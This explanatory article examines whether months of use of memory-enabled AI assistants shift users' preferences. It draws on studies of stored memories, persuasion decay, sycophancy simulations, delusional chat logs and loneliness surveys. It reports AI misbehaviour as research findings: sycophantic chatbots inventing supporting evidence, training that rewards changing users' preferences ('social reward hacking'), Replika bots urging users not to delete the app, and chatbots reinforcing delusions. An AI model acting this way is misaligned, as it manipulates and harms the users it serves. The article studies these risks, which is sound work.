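# How months of use of an AI assistant with memory can change what people want

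## What assistants remember, and what it means to shape a preference over time

An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, answers requests in ordinary language using a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text. Early versions started every conversation from nothing. Since 2024 these products have gained memory, which means they keep information about a user from one conversation and use it in later ones. Many people now use one assistant for months or years and bring it their work, health questions and quarrels. Researchers have begun to ask whether small influences on what these people want add up over that time, and whether memory makes those influences stronger.

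### How a remark becomes part of a later answer

The language model usually stays the same from one chat to the next. Memory is text stored outside the model. When a user sends a message, the product's software picks out some of that text and passes it to the model with the message, and the model uses both to write its answer. The software has to be selective because a model can take in only a limited amount at once. Google's Gemini 3 model accepts up to a million tokens (short chunks of text), and Venkatachary (2026) notes in *Building Personal Intelligence* that one user's mail and photos often exceed that limit by orders of magnitude.

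Assistants save some facts because the user asks them to. A user types "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July", an example from OpenAI's *Dreaming*, and the system adds the fact to a list. Assistants also save facts without being asked. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wrote only that he preferred work-life balance, and ChatGPT saved it.

Assistants can also search old conversations and copy relevant passages into the model's input. In an example from OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, a user who once mentioned liking Thai food later asks what to have for lunch, and ChatGPT may take the remark into account. A model can also write a profile of the user. OpenAI gives the name "dreaming" to a background process that reads many chats, writes a summary of the user and keeps revising it, so that a note about an upcoming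 trip later becomes a note about a past one. Assistants can also draw on connected data, such as mail, photos and search history, which the user may never have shared in a chat.

In March, a hypothetical user named Ruth asks an assistant to shorten a letter to her landlord and mentions that she has quarrelled with her sister and doesn't want to bother her friends with it again. During the chat, the model may save the note "user prefers not to discuss family problems with friends" to its memory. Ruth was talking about one bad week, but the note has no date. Real entries can lose detail in the same way. Dash and colleagues report that when a user asked for "bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT saved a note that the user likes Nirvana.

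Over the following weeks, a background process may merge the line about Ruth with others into a profile. In late April she opens a new chat and asks how to spend a free weekend. The software selects the line as relevant, and the answer suggests a long walk and an early night, and offers to talk through the trouble with her sister. Without the line, the suggestions might well have included seeing a friend. Ruth sees only the answer, and the software can draw on her reply when it writes the next entry.

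Memory often just makes the answer better. In an OpenAI demonstration, a user asks for help planning a few free days at the end of a work trip to Singapore. Without memory, the assistant suggests the famous sights. With memory, it plans the days around wildlife photography, plays down the city's food halls because the user dislikes cramped seating, and specifies a hotel with strong air conditioning.

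Other cases are less welcome. Hindustan Times' *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn’t Always a Good Thing* describes a hypothetical user who mentions money worries in a chat about something else. When the user asks for career advice weeks later, the chatbot favours higher-paying jobs over ones that might suit them better, without saying why. Joshua Joseph, chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told the paper that memory "definitely steers" results and that "we don't really know how much". The article also reports the real case of Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer in Utah, who told a chatbot about his separation so that it would leave his wife out of a travel plan. It later blamed his crowded schedule and a frustrating day at work on the divorce.

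### What the main products do in late 2026

ChatGPT uses all five kinds of memory. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail among the sources, depending on plan and region. In June 2026 OpenAI began moving users from the list of saved facts to a profile that the dreaming process keeps current, starting with paying customers in the United States. Where the option exists, users can go back to the list. They can also read and correct a summary of the profile, and a panel under some answers lists chats, files or emails used to produce them. OpenAI warns that the summary may omit details and that the panel may not show every factor that shaped a response.

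Claude used to write a single summary of a user's chats and update it every 24 hours, and some business customers still have that version. Anthropic announced in August 2026, in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, that Claude now saves what it learns as the chat goes on, sorting it by topic into short files that the user can read, edit or delete. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, memory is on by default for individual accounts, and paying users can also have Claude search their old conversations. Claude leaves out health, religion, politics and similar subjects unless the user opts in. It does keep notes on the people in a user's life, so Ruth's sister could well end up in a file.

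Gemini learns from past chats by default, according to Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*, but it uses data from connected apps only if the user chooses to link them. Google's *Personal Intelligence* describes the app-linking feature as a beta for adults that is not yet available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom or Nigeria.

Venkatachary acknowledges that Gemini may plan a trip to Australia around coffee shops because the user likes coffee, or suggest an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has left. It may also recommend a steakhouse a week after the user said that he doesn't usually eat steak. Google offers these as illustrations and gives no figures for how often such errors occur.

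Users can also move what one assistant remembers to another. With the tool in Google's *Make the switch*, a user asks another assistant to summarise their preferences and pastes the result into Gemini. Microsoft's Copilot and Meta's assistant also have memory, and Kumari reports in *AI memory explained* that Apple presented an assistant in 2026 that can search a user's messages, emails and photos.

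### What ChatGPT stored about its users

Company pages describe what a system may store. Dash and colleagues studied what ChatGPT had stored in practice, relying on European data protection law, which entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds on them. They recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users, most in Europe and the United States, who obtained their chat histories and donated them. Each participant had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. Sixty-five of the histories contained a total of 2,050 memory entries.

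Users had asked for 84 of those entries, and ChatGPT created the other 96 per cent unprompted. The researchers identified requests by searching the user's preceding message for words such as "remember", "store" or "add to memory". They would have missed requests worded differently, so the true share of unprompted entries may be slightly lower.

The researchers then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to label what each entry was about, and checked a sample by hand. They found psychological information, meaning references to the user's state of mind, in 52 per cent of entries. Desires, which included preferences, wishes and goals, appeared in 73 per cent of these psychological entries, or about 38 per cent of all entries. Emotions appeared in 14 per cent of the psychological entries and beliefs in 11 per cent. One entry recorded that a user sometimes felt lonely despite having friends and family,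 and was looking for more companionship.

GPT-4o rated 77 per cent of the memory entries as direct statements or paraphrases of what the user had written, 14 per cent as reasonable inferences and 9 per cent as having weak or no support. Dash and colleagues also looked for signs that old entries influence new ones. The overlap in wording between an entry and the user's earlier material rose from 70 to 84 per cent when they added memories from past conversations to the comparison. They interpreted this as possible influence, but the evidence is weak because a longer text has more words to match.

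Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found that 95 per cent of 7,051 entries from 766 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan were unprompted, nearly the same share as before, in a very different group. Their search also caught misspellings and several local languages, though it has the weakness of any keyword test. They give examples of ChatGPT recording temporary complaints as lasting traits, such as writing that a user "experiences" a cough and evening fever, but they did not count how often this happened.

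Both results are in tension with OpenAI's description of saved memories as details that users "have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember", though OpenAI's fuller help page acknowledges that the system can save things on its own. Both studies examined only the older saved memories, so outsiders still know little about what the newer profiles contain.

### Preference, drift, cumulative shaping and compounding

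Suppose Ruth uses her assistant for a year. In January, when something goes wrong, she wants to call a friend. By December she wants to tell the assistant first, and her friends hear about it later or not at all.

Ruth's preference is what she wants or would choose, not what she believes to be true. She may come to believe that the assistant gives sound advice but not want to confide in it. Her behaviour can also be a misleading guide to her preference. She may type out her troubles at two in the morning only because her friends are asleep, and still prefer to talk to them.

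Drift is a slow change in a preference over many sessions (a session is one uninterrupted conversation), whatever the cause. For example, if in January Ruth would want to take eight of every ten personal troubles to a friend first, and in December only three, her preference has drifted by five troubles in ten.

The assistant need not have caused all of that. Perhaps two of Ruth's closest friends moved abroad in the summer, and even without an assistant she would have wanted to take only six troubles in ten to a friend by December. Cumulative shaping is the part of her drift that the assistant caused, added up over sessions:

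- total drift: 8 − 3 = 5
- drift that would have happened anyway: 8 − 6 = 2
- cumulative shaping: 6 − 3 = 3

The answer therefore depends on the baseline used to measure the change. It is five if the baseline is Ruth's earlier preference, and three if it is the preference she would have had without the assistant. A researcher can ask Ruth about the first in January, but nobody can observe the second directly. Cumulative shaping can also happen without anyone intending it, since convenience or a sympathetic tone could be enough.

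Compounding is cumulative shaping in which earlier change makes later change larger. For example, as Ruth confides more, the assistant might remember more about her and give answers that fit her better, leading her to confide still more. Researchers have only begun to test whether memory has this effect on real users. To see why compounding matters, suppose that in the first month the assistant shifts Ruth's preference by one trouble in a hundred.

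| What happens after the first month | Total shift after a year |
|---|---|
| Each month adds the same amount, and all of it lasts | 1.2 troubles in ten |
| Each month's shift is 16 per cent larger than the last, and all of it lasts | about 3.1 troubles in ten |
| Each month adds the same amount, but half of the accumulated shift fades before the next | about 0.2 troubles in ten |

The last row depends on retention, the share of a shift that lasts until the next session or week. All three paths have the same first month, so a study that measured Ruth only at the end of that month could not distinguish them.

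### General assistants and companion apps

Companies sell general assistants like Ruth's for writing, planning and answering questions. They sell companion apps, such as Replika, for friendship, romance or emotional support. The word "companion" alone covers any AI system that people use in those ways, whatever its maker intended. Ruth first opened her assistant for help with a letter to her landlord, but by December it is a companion to her.

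Marketing has also made this distinction less clear. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) collects phrases that companies have used to sell memory. In April 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, claimed that Copilot remembers "who you are" as well as what you tell it, and Meta marketed its app as "built to get to know you".

The distinction still matters for interpreting the evidence, because people who download a companion app are already looking for company. They may differ from people who start using an assistant for office work and gradually come to use it for company, so a change seen in one group may not occur in the other.

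Some people think small influences like those on Ruth compound over months into a large change. Others think the influences level off or fade, or that the change was already under way before the person began using the assistant. A third group accepts that people change over a long relationship with an assistant and thinks this can be entirely appropriate, as it is with friends.

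## The view that influence compounds over months

People who think influence compounds accept that a single evening with the assistant does very little to Ruth. But they think she comes back the next evening slightly changed, and the assistant's response to her as she is now can move her a little further.

Researchers who test chatbots for manipulation usually look for it within one conversation. In *Long-term Measurements*, a position paper led from Google, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) worry more about persuasion spread across many sessions, which is harder to detect. They call an effect "longitudinal" if it grows stronger with prolonged use or appears only then. Older technologies have had such effects too. Feeds tuned for clicks can encourage addictive use, and people who rely on GPS can lose some of their ability to navigate. Mitchell and colleagues expect larger effects from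 chatbots, which can adapt to a user, remember them and seem human. The paper presents an argument and a research plan, with no new data.

People working on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want, usually assume that those wants are already fixed. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) say they think that a long relationship with an AI changes both what people want and the feedback they give about how well the system meets those wants. They call the task of allowing for this socioaffective alignment. If Ruth comes to want a confidant and to rate sympathetic answers more highly, the assistant will appear to serve her better in December than it did in January, even though it may have helped create the want it now satisfies.

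In early 2025, Kirk and colleagues listed three features of close human relationships: each person's behaviour affects the other, neither could be replaced by someone else, and past exchanges influence later ones. At the time, most chats with AI systems still started from scratch and lacked these features. Memory now lets past exchanges influence later ones for many users.

### How a small change could feed itself

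Using an assistant can make a person more likely to use it again. Ruth confides in it once because it is late and her friends are asleep. The assistant replies at once and asks nothing in return, so the next time something goes wrong she thinks of it sooner. As she rings her friends less often, the friendships weaken, and she has fewer other people to tell. Kirk and colleagues note that loneliness often comes before a strong attachment to an AI system, and warn of a cycle in which people rely on it more and more at the expense of human bonds. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025), a paper by psychiatrists and AI researchers, describes how this could happen to socially anxious people. A chatbot won't reject them, so they may choose it over human company, and then have fewer chances to find out that their fears about people are wrong.

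Experiments support part of this loop. According to a summary in *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that sycophantic answers, which affirm the user more than is warranted, increased people's trust in an AI system, their preference for it and their dependence on it. That could explain why people come back, but it doesn't establish that coming back makes the next shift larger.

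Ruth also tells the assistant more as she comes to trust it, and it can use what she says in its next answer. In March it had a note about a quarrel, but by June it might have notes on her sister's temper, her worries about money and the kind of reply that calms her down. Its answers would then fit her better than a new assistant's could. Kirk and colleagues expect people to find such a system hard to replace. They add that people take advice more readily from those they feel close to, so a better fit could bring a closer bond, more disclosure and more influence per answer. Dash and colleagues found wants and goals in more than a third of the entries ChatGPT had saved, but this doesn't show whether a fuller record makes the answers more influential.

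Ruth's friends may also seem worse company than the assistant. It appears to grasp her point immediately and never needs her to listen or cheer it up in return. After months of this, a friend who misunderstands her may seem worse company than in January, although the friend hasn't changed. Ruth then confides in the assistant more, and her expectations of people rise again. Kirk and colleagues fear that relationships without friction could leave people less able to compromise, handle conflict or accept that others differ from them.

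The evidence for this loop is limited. Mitchell and colleagues cite *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*, a three-week trial by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) whose title states its finding. Three weeks is long enough to see people begin making the comparison, but too short to show whether their standard keeps rising. Teixeira, Shergill and Laban (2026) argue in *Human–AI interactions reshape the self and our social networks* that habits people form with chatbots also spread into their conversations with one another. If so, even a friend who rarely uses an assistant could feel some of the effect.

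The way companies train assistants can create a slower feedback loop. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people score answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what scored well. People tend to like information that supports what they already believe, so Dohnány and colleagues think a model can learn to validate users because validation feels good to the people scoring it. If those people have spent months with an earlier version, their scores may also reflect tastes that version gave them. The next version would then suit those tastes better, and the company would release it to everyone.

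Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, worked out formally why training might reward a system for changing its users. In their example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man, Bob, or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them and scores the first exposure at −100. But exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each later exposure at +100. If the developer trains the system to maximize the total of the scores Bob gives at each moment, the system loses 100 points on the first step, breaks even on the second and is ahead from the third, so converting Bob is the best policy over any run of more than two steps.

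Using only the original Bob's scores would protect him from conspiracy theories, but Carroll and colleagues show that this approach fails in other cases. A therapy chatbot trained on what a patient wanted at the start could go on encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that the patient would later have come to question. The researchers compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count, and each either rewarded unwanted influence or made the system too cautious to be practical. These results describe what training would reward in simplified settings, and a commercial assistant may not behave that way.

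Kirk and colleagues call the danger "social reward hacking". A system uses social cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions in ways that bring short-term rewards, such as longer chats or better ratings, but harm the user's long-term well-being. They note that some Replika chatbots have urged users not to delete the app. They worry most about changes that neither the system nor the user intends, because there is no attacker to guard against.

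### Loops in the laboratory

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, built a loop between people and an AI system. Fifty people saw groups of 12 faces, each group for half a second, and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were more sad than happy, but people answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition system on these answers, and it answered "more sad" for 65 per cent of new groups.

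The system exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When individual answers are hard to predict, a system can score better by favouring the more common one. Glickman and Sharot checked this by training the system on accurate answers, 3 per cent of which they had switched to "more sad". Its bias stayed at 3 points. When they trained it on random answers with the same 3-point tilt, it answered "more sad" every time. People's ratings of chatbot answers are probably inconsistent too, so training on them might also turn a mild common preference into a strong one. However, this experiment used an image classifier.

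Next, 50 new people judged 300 groups of faces, answering each time before they saw the system's answer. They had shown almost no bias when working alone beforehand. They answered "more sad" 50.7 per cent of the time in the first block of 50 trials with the system, and 61.4 per cent in the last block. People who saw answers from human partners showed no such rise. Both the content of the answers and their label mattered. When the researchers passed off the AI's answers as human, "more sad" answers rose only to 55.3 per cent, and when they passed off human answers as the AI's, only to 54.6 per cent.

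So small influences can add up when people meet them repeatedly, but the experiment did not demonstrate compounding within one person. The AI system's answers did not depend on what the participants did, so they were learning from a fixed source. They finished at 61 per cent, short of the system's 65, and with more trials their bias might have stopped near the system's own. Feedback occurred only between groups, when one group's answers trained the system and the system then influenced another group.

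Glickman and Sharot also found that repeatedly working with an accurate algorithm improved people's judgement. In a separate task, where people estimated what share of moving dots was travelling to the right, it reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. Glickman and Sharot tested judgements about faces, dots and similar matters, not preferences, and they leave open how long the effects last.

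### Loops in which both sides respond

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated a conversation in which the user and the chatbot respond to each other. They wanted to understand cases like that of Eugene Torres, an accountant who began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025 and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe.

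The simulated user is a perfect reasoner who follows Bayes' rule, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. In their example she wants to know whether vaccines are safe, and starts by giving both answers equal odds. Vaccines are in fact safe. Each round of the conversation then has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion. The more strongly she leans towards an answer, the more likely she is to voice it.
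2. The chatbot looks at two pieces of news, each with a 60 per cent chance of pointing to the truth.
3. The chatbot reports one of them. If it is being impartial, it picks one at random and reports it truthfully. If it is being sycophantic, it reports or invents whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced.
4. The user revises her belief, treating the report as impartial.

With these settings, each report multiplies the odds of one answer by 1.5. A lead of twelve reports for one side is enough to take the user from even odds to more than 99 per cent certainty. Once she leans towards the false answer, she voices it more often and the sycophantic chatbot supports it more often, which makes her lean further.

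Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven levels of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99 per cent sure of the falsehood. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened significantly more often when the chatbot was sycophantic in just a tenth of its replies. When the chatbot was always sycophantic, half the users became that sure, because they received no reliable information and the first opinion they voiced decided the outcome.

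To test whether the loop itself mattered, the researchers also simulated a chatbot that made things up at random, whatever the user had said. It misled fewer users at every level. They then tried restricting the sycophantic chatbot to true statements and making the user aware that it might be sycophantic. Each change lowered the rate of false certainty, but sycophancy still raised the rate with both in place, since a chatbot can mislead by choosing which true statements to mention.

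This is good evidence that such a loop can work even when the user isn't foolish, but it is weaker evidence about Ruth. Chandra and colleagues modelled beliefs, not wants, and chose the simulation's settings because they seemed plausible. Their perfect reasoner also has complete retention, so every report keeps its full weight to the end of the conversation, and the simulation includes no friends who might tell the user something different.

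Dohnány and colleagues also simulated both sides of the conversation. They had two copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, play a user and a chatbot in 300 ten-turn conversations about a worrying event at work. They varied how paranoid the two were and found that each one's paranoia increased the other's. They accept that a language model playing a user can reveal little about how people think, but the result suggests that the chatbot adapts to paranoid users in unhelpful ways.

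In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) looked for the same kind of loop in real conversations, which are harder to interpret. They analysed 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots, whom they found through a support group and media contacts. They used a language model to label whether each message endorsed a delusion. It labelled 15 per cent of the people's messages and 29 per cent of the chatbots' messages as doing so.

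Mehta and colleagues then fitted a statistical model in which every delusional message gives a push that fades over the following turns. The influence builds up if the next push arrives before the last one has faded, and otherwise dies away. The model fitted the logs much better when it allowed chatbots to influence people than when it allowed only people to influence chatbots. People had a strong but brief effect on chatbots, while chatbots had a weaker but longer-lasting effect on people. Over a whole conversation, the largest influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. A related paper, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), found that chatbots attributed grand significance to the user in 37.5 per cent of their messages.

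The researchers sought these people out because something had gone wrong, so they are unusual. The method also can't rule out an outside cause, such as a worsening illness, that affected what people wrote and so how the chatbots replied. Even if the estimates are right, the influence of one chatbot message on a person halved in less than one turn, so almost nothing was left after five turns. The chatbots' influence persisted in these conversations because new messages kept arriving. We can't tell from half-lives measured in turns how much of a shift remains the following week.

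### How a weekly push could become a large change in a year

The same competition between building up and fading can run from week to week, and a simple formula describes it. The values below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them over a year.

next week's shift = (retention + feedback) × this week's shift + weekly push

The shift is the cumulative shaping of Ruth's preference, and retention is measured from one week to the next. Feedback is the further shift that the existing shift produces through the loops, for example because Ruth now uses the assistant more and tells it more. The weekly push is what a week of conversations adds regardless of how far her preference has already shifted. The three paths in the earlier table used versions of this formula with monthly steps.

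The formula measures the shift in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people differ. Suppose people's wish to confide in an assistant follows a bell curve and Ruth starts in the middle. A shift of 0.2 standard deviations would put her above about 58 per cent of people, and a shift of 1.8 would put her above about 96 per cent.

Suppose the weekly push is 0.02 and retention is 0.9, so a shift loses a tenth of its size each week. Without feedback, Ruth's shift is 0.02 after one week and 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.038 after two. With feedback of 0.12, retention and feedback add up to 1.02, and the shift after two weeks is 1.02 × 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.0404.

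| Weeks of use | Shift without feedback | Shift with feedback of 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 4 | 0.069 | 0.082 |
| 12 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| 26 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| 52 | 0.20 | 1.80 |

After four weeks the two cases differ by only about 0.014 standard deviations, which a trial could detect only with a very large number of people. After a year, the shift with feedback is nine times the shift without it. Without feedback, Ruth's shift levels off near 0.20, where the tenth that fades each week equals the 0.02 she gains. With feedback, the loops add 12 per cent of the shift each week while only 10 per cent fades, so the shift keeps growing. Halfway through the year, the loops are adding about 0.08 a week, four times the original push.

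The result depends on whether retention and feedback add up to more than one. With feedback of 0.05, for example, they add up to 0.95. The shift is then 0.074 after four weeks and 0.37 after a year, and it can never pass 0.40. The loops double the final effect in this case, but the change in Ruth remains modest. A large change requires loops strong enough to outweigh the fading, and none of the experiments or simulations described here measured the strength of the loops or the rate of fading from week to week.

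The loops also depend on Ruth continuing to use the assistant. If she stopped for four weeks, there would be no new push and no feedback, and with retention of 0.9 about a third of her shift would fade. In the compounding case, her shift would fall from 1.80 to about 1.18, which is still large. Retention might be different after a year, though, because some friends might have stopped ringing, and that change in her life could keep the preference in place without the assistant.

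The formula puts no upper limit on how far a preference can shift, which is unrealistic. A second year at the same rate would take Ruth's shift to 6.8 standard deviations, which is implausible for any human preference, and she can't take more than all of her troubles to the assistant. Feedback would have to weaken at some point. People who expect compounding can accept this and still expect a large change before it happens, but if Ruth reached the limit in the second month, she would be much as she was.

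## The view that effects level off, fade or were there before

Ruth's shift can keep growing for a year only if most of each week's change lasts and each change makes the next one larger. People who doubt this kind of compounding expect the assistant's appeal to wear off and the effect of each conversation to fade. They also suspect that some of the change was under way before Ruth started using the app. They can accept that she is different by December and still think the assistant caused little of the difference.

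### The appeal may wear off

People get used to most things they meet repeatedly, which psychologists call habituation. In March, Ruth may be touched that the assistant answers her kindly at two in the morning. By September she can predict its suggestions, and she skims the sympathetic opening. Each week's conversations would then influence her a little less than the last.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Schoenegger and colleagues, 2025) reports a decline of this sort within a single experiment. People answered a series of questions while a language model tried to talk them into particular answers, some right and some wrong. The model became less persuasive as the questions went on, perhaps because people had grown more attuned to its style. But it lost influence only when it argued for wrong answers. People may have been learning to distrust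 a bad adviser, and Ruth has less reason to distrust an assistant whose suggestions mostly work.

Suppose Ruth's weekly push, 0.02 standard deviations in the earlier example, shrinks by 5 per cent each week. With retention of 0.9 and no feedback, her shift would peak at about 0.10 after three months and fall below 0.03 by the end of the year. With feedback of 0.12, it would reach about 0.78 by then. That is less than half the 1.80 she would have reached with a constant push, but it is still large and would still be growing. So habituation prevents a large change only if it also weakens the loops, for example because Ruth opens the app less often. People who expect compounding can reply that habits often outlast enjoyment, so Ruth may stop enjoying the assistant and still turn to it first when something goes wrong.

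### How much of a shift survives

Persuasion researchers have measured fading by contacting people again long after they talked to an AI system. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) waited longest, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In three of their four experiments, people rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. Some spent about 14 minutes discussing the proposal with an AI system that argued for it or with a human persuader. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about something non-political.

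In September 2026, 2,782 of these people rated the proposals again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The AI systems had moved this group by 12.9 points, of which 1.9 remained. Human persuaders, who included championship debaters and professional canvassers, had moved people by 7.3 points, and the 0.4 that remained was too small to distinguish from zero.

In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to an AI system raised the average gift by 21 pence over the comparison group. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave people another £1 and detected no effect on donations. This result may be more relevant to Ruth than the results on policy, because a donation is a choice, whereas agreement with a policy is partly a belief about what would work.

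Two other studies checked for effects after one month. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier paper led by Hackenburg, UK adults discussed political statements with GPT-4o. *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, studied the 2024 US presidential election. More than 2,300 Americans each talked for about six minutes to a chatbot that favoured one of the candidates, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* puts the immediate shift at two to three points out of 100.

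| Study | What the conversation changed | Time to follow-up | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | Political attitudes | 1 month | 36 to 42 per cent |
| Lin and colleagues | Support for a candidate | 1 month | About a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Policy attitudes | 5 to 10 months | 14 per cent |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Charitable giving | About 4.5 months | None detectable |

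The one-month figures correspond to a weekly retention of about 0.8, lower than the 0.9 assumed for Ruth. At 0.8 and without feedback loops, her shift would level off at 0.10 instead of 0.20. The loops would have to add more than 20 per cent of the shift each week to outweigh the fading.

But at that rate almost nothing would be left after ten months, and Hackenburg and colleagues still found 14 per cent of the original effect. The studies used different models and topics, but together they suggest that most of a shift fades within weeks and a small remainder lasts much longer. If a seventh of each week's push never faded, these remainders would add about 0.15 to Ruth's shift each year, even without a loop. The size of the remainder is uncertain, because the margin of error on the 1.9 points runs from 0.4 to 3.3, or from 3 to 26 per cent of the original effect. Hackenburg and colleagues also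 didn't register the follow-up in advance, although they did register the main experiments.

Another effect seems to have lasted better. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) describes a trial with 400 people in which a reflective conversation with an AI system increased intellectual humility, the readiness to accept that one might be wrong. The gain was just as large 14 days later. However, given the margin of error, nearly half of it could have been lost, so it might have been fading as quickly as the effect on political attitudes.

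Two studies of moral views also found effects that lasted. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found changes still present after 14 to 16 days, though only 47 people completed the follow-up. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) compared chatbots that favoured following moral rules with chatbots that favoured whatever brings the best results. The shift towards rules had partly faded by the follow-up, but support for rules was still higher than at the start. The shift towards results did not fade significantly.

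People may also hold on to arguments better when they make them themselves. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) reports tentative signs that people who argued against their own political position became better at seeing the other side, and that this gain came later but lasted longer. The sample was small, and the researchers want a larger one before relying on the pattern. It could matter for Ruth, who writes half of every conversation and gives the assistant her own reasons for not wanting to ring her sister.

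Researchers measure fading as a shrinking gap between people who had the conversation and people who didn't. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) tested methods of correcting misconceptions. A personalised AI dialogue did better than a textbook passage at first, but had lost much of its lead by two months. Both still did better than a neutral conversation. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed this kind of result and concluded that a gap may change because the comparison group has moved. If everyone Ruth's age comes to confide less in friends over the next few years, with or without an assistant, the cumulative shaping of her preference could fall to zero even though she never went back to ringing her friends.

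People who expect effects to compound can reply that these studies measured what happens after the influence stops. The participants had one short conversation on a topic, or at most a few, and then months without another. Ruth talks to her assistant every week, so she is influenced again before the last effect has faded. Hackenburg and colleagues want future work to test whether repeated conversations "sustain or compound" the effects. *Talk2AI* (2026) provides roughly the right kind of data, from people who discussed the same topic with an AI system over four weeks and answered questions about persuasion after each session.

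The studies are also mostly about public questions. Anyone who has come to favour a policy will hear the case against it from the news, their family and their colleagues. Ruth's wish to confide in an assistant may meet much less opposition, particularly if her friends don't know about it. She could therefore keep more of the change than the political studies suggest, but nobody has measured this for a preference like hers.

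### People may have been lonely already

People who use an AI system for company differed in some ways from other people before they started, which is known as selection. *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, from the Finnish research institute HIIT, describes a study of Replika users led from Aalto University. Many of the 18 people interviewed said they had turned to a companion during loneliness, grief or a break-up. The researchers also compared the Reddit posts of nearly 2,000 users in the year before and the year after they first mentioned Replika. Their posts came to contain more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of similar people in comparison groups. The comparison removes lasting differences between the groups, but it can't fully remove the effect of a break-up that both led someone to Replika and made the following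 months worse.

Surveys of companion users may disagree partly because of who chooses to use companions. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with few social ties who seek emotional support from companions. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* found that older adults in Guangzhou, China, who used AI for company were less lonely than others, though the more dependent users were lonelier. Neither finding establishes whether the loneliness or the use came first.

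Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed the same adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year, at four-month intervals. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that the sample included 2,149 people with an average age of 40, of whom 979 completed all four surveys. In each survey, participants reported how often they had used chatbots socially, for example for advice on life decisions or for regular conversation. They also answered one question on how emotionally isolated they felt and a broader set on how connected they were to other people. The researchers accounted for events such as moving house or ending a relationship.

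People who felt more isolated, or less connected, tended to use chatbots more four months later. In the other direction, people who increased their social use of chatbots tended to feel more isolated at the next survey, but their broader sense of connection did not fall significantly. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn says she would expect changes to be "relatively subtle" and to show up more in feelings of isolation than in people's more stable view of themselves.

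Both sides can cite these findings. People who expect effects to compound describe this kind of loop, in which loneliness leads to more use and more use leads to more loneliness. But the strength of a loop is the product of its two links. If, for example, each link passed on a fifth of a change, the loop would return only a twenty-fifth of it. Between 26 and 30 per cent of people reported social use in any one survey, and the average frequency did not change significantly over the year. A strong loop in most users should have raised the average, and strong habituation should have lowered it. An average can still hide a few people who use chatbots more and more while others stop.

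The panel has other weaknesses. Fewer than half the participants completed every survey, and those who dropped out may have changed differently from those who stayed. Participants chose how much to use chatbots, so something the surveys missed, such as starting to work nights, could have increased both use and isolation. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and advise against strong conclusions. They also measured loneliness rather than preferences, and a lonely person may still want human company as much as ever.

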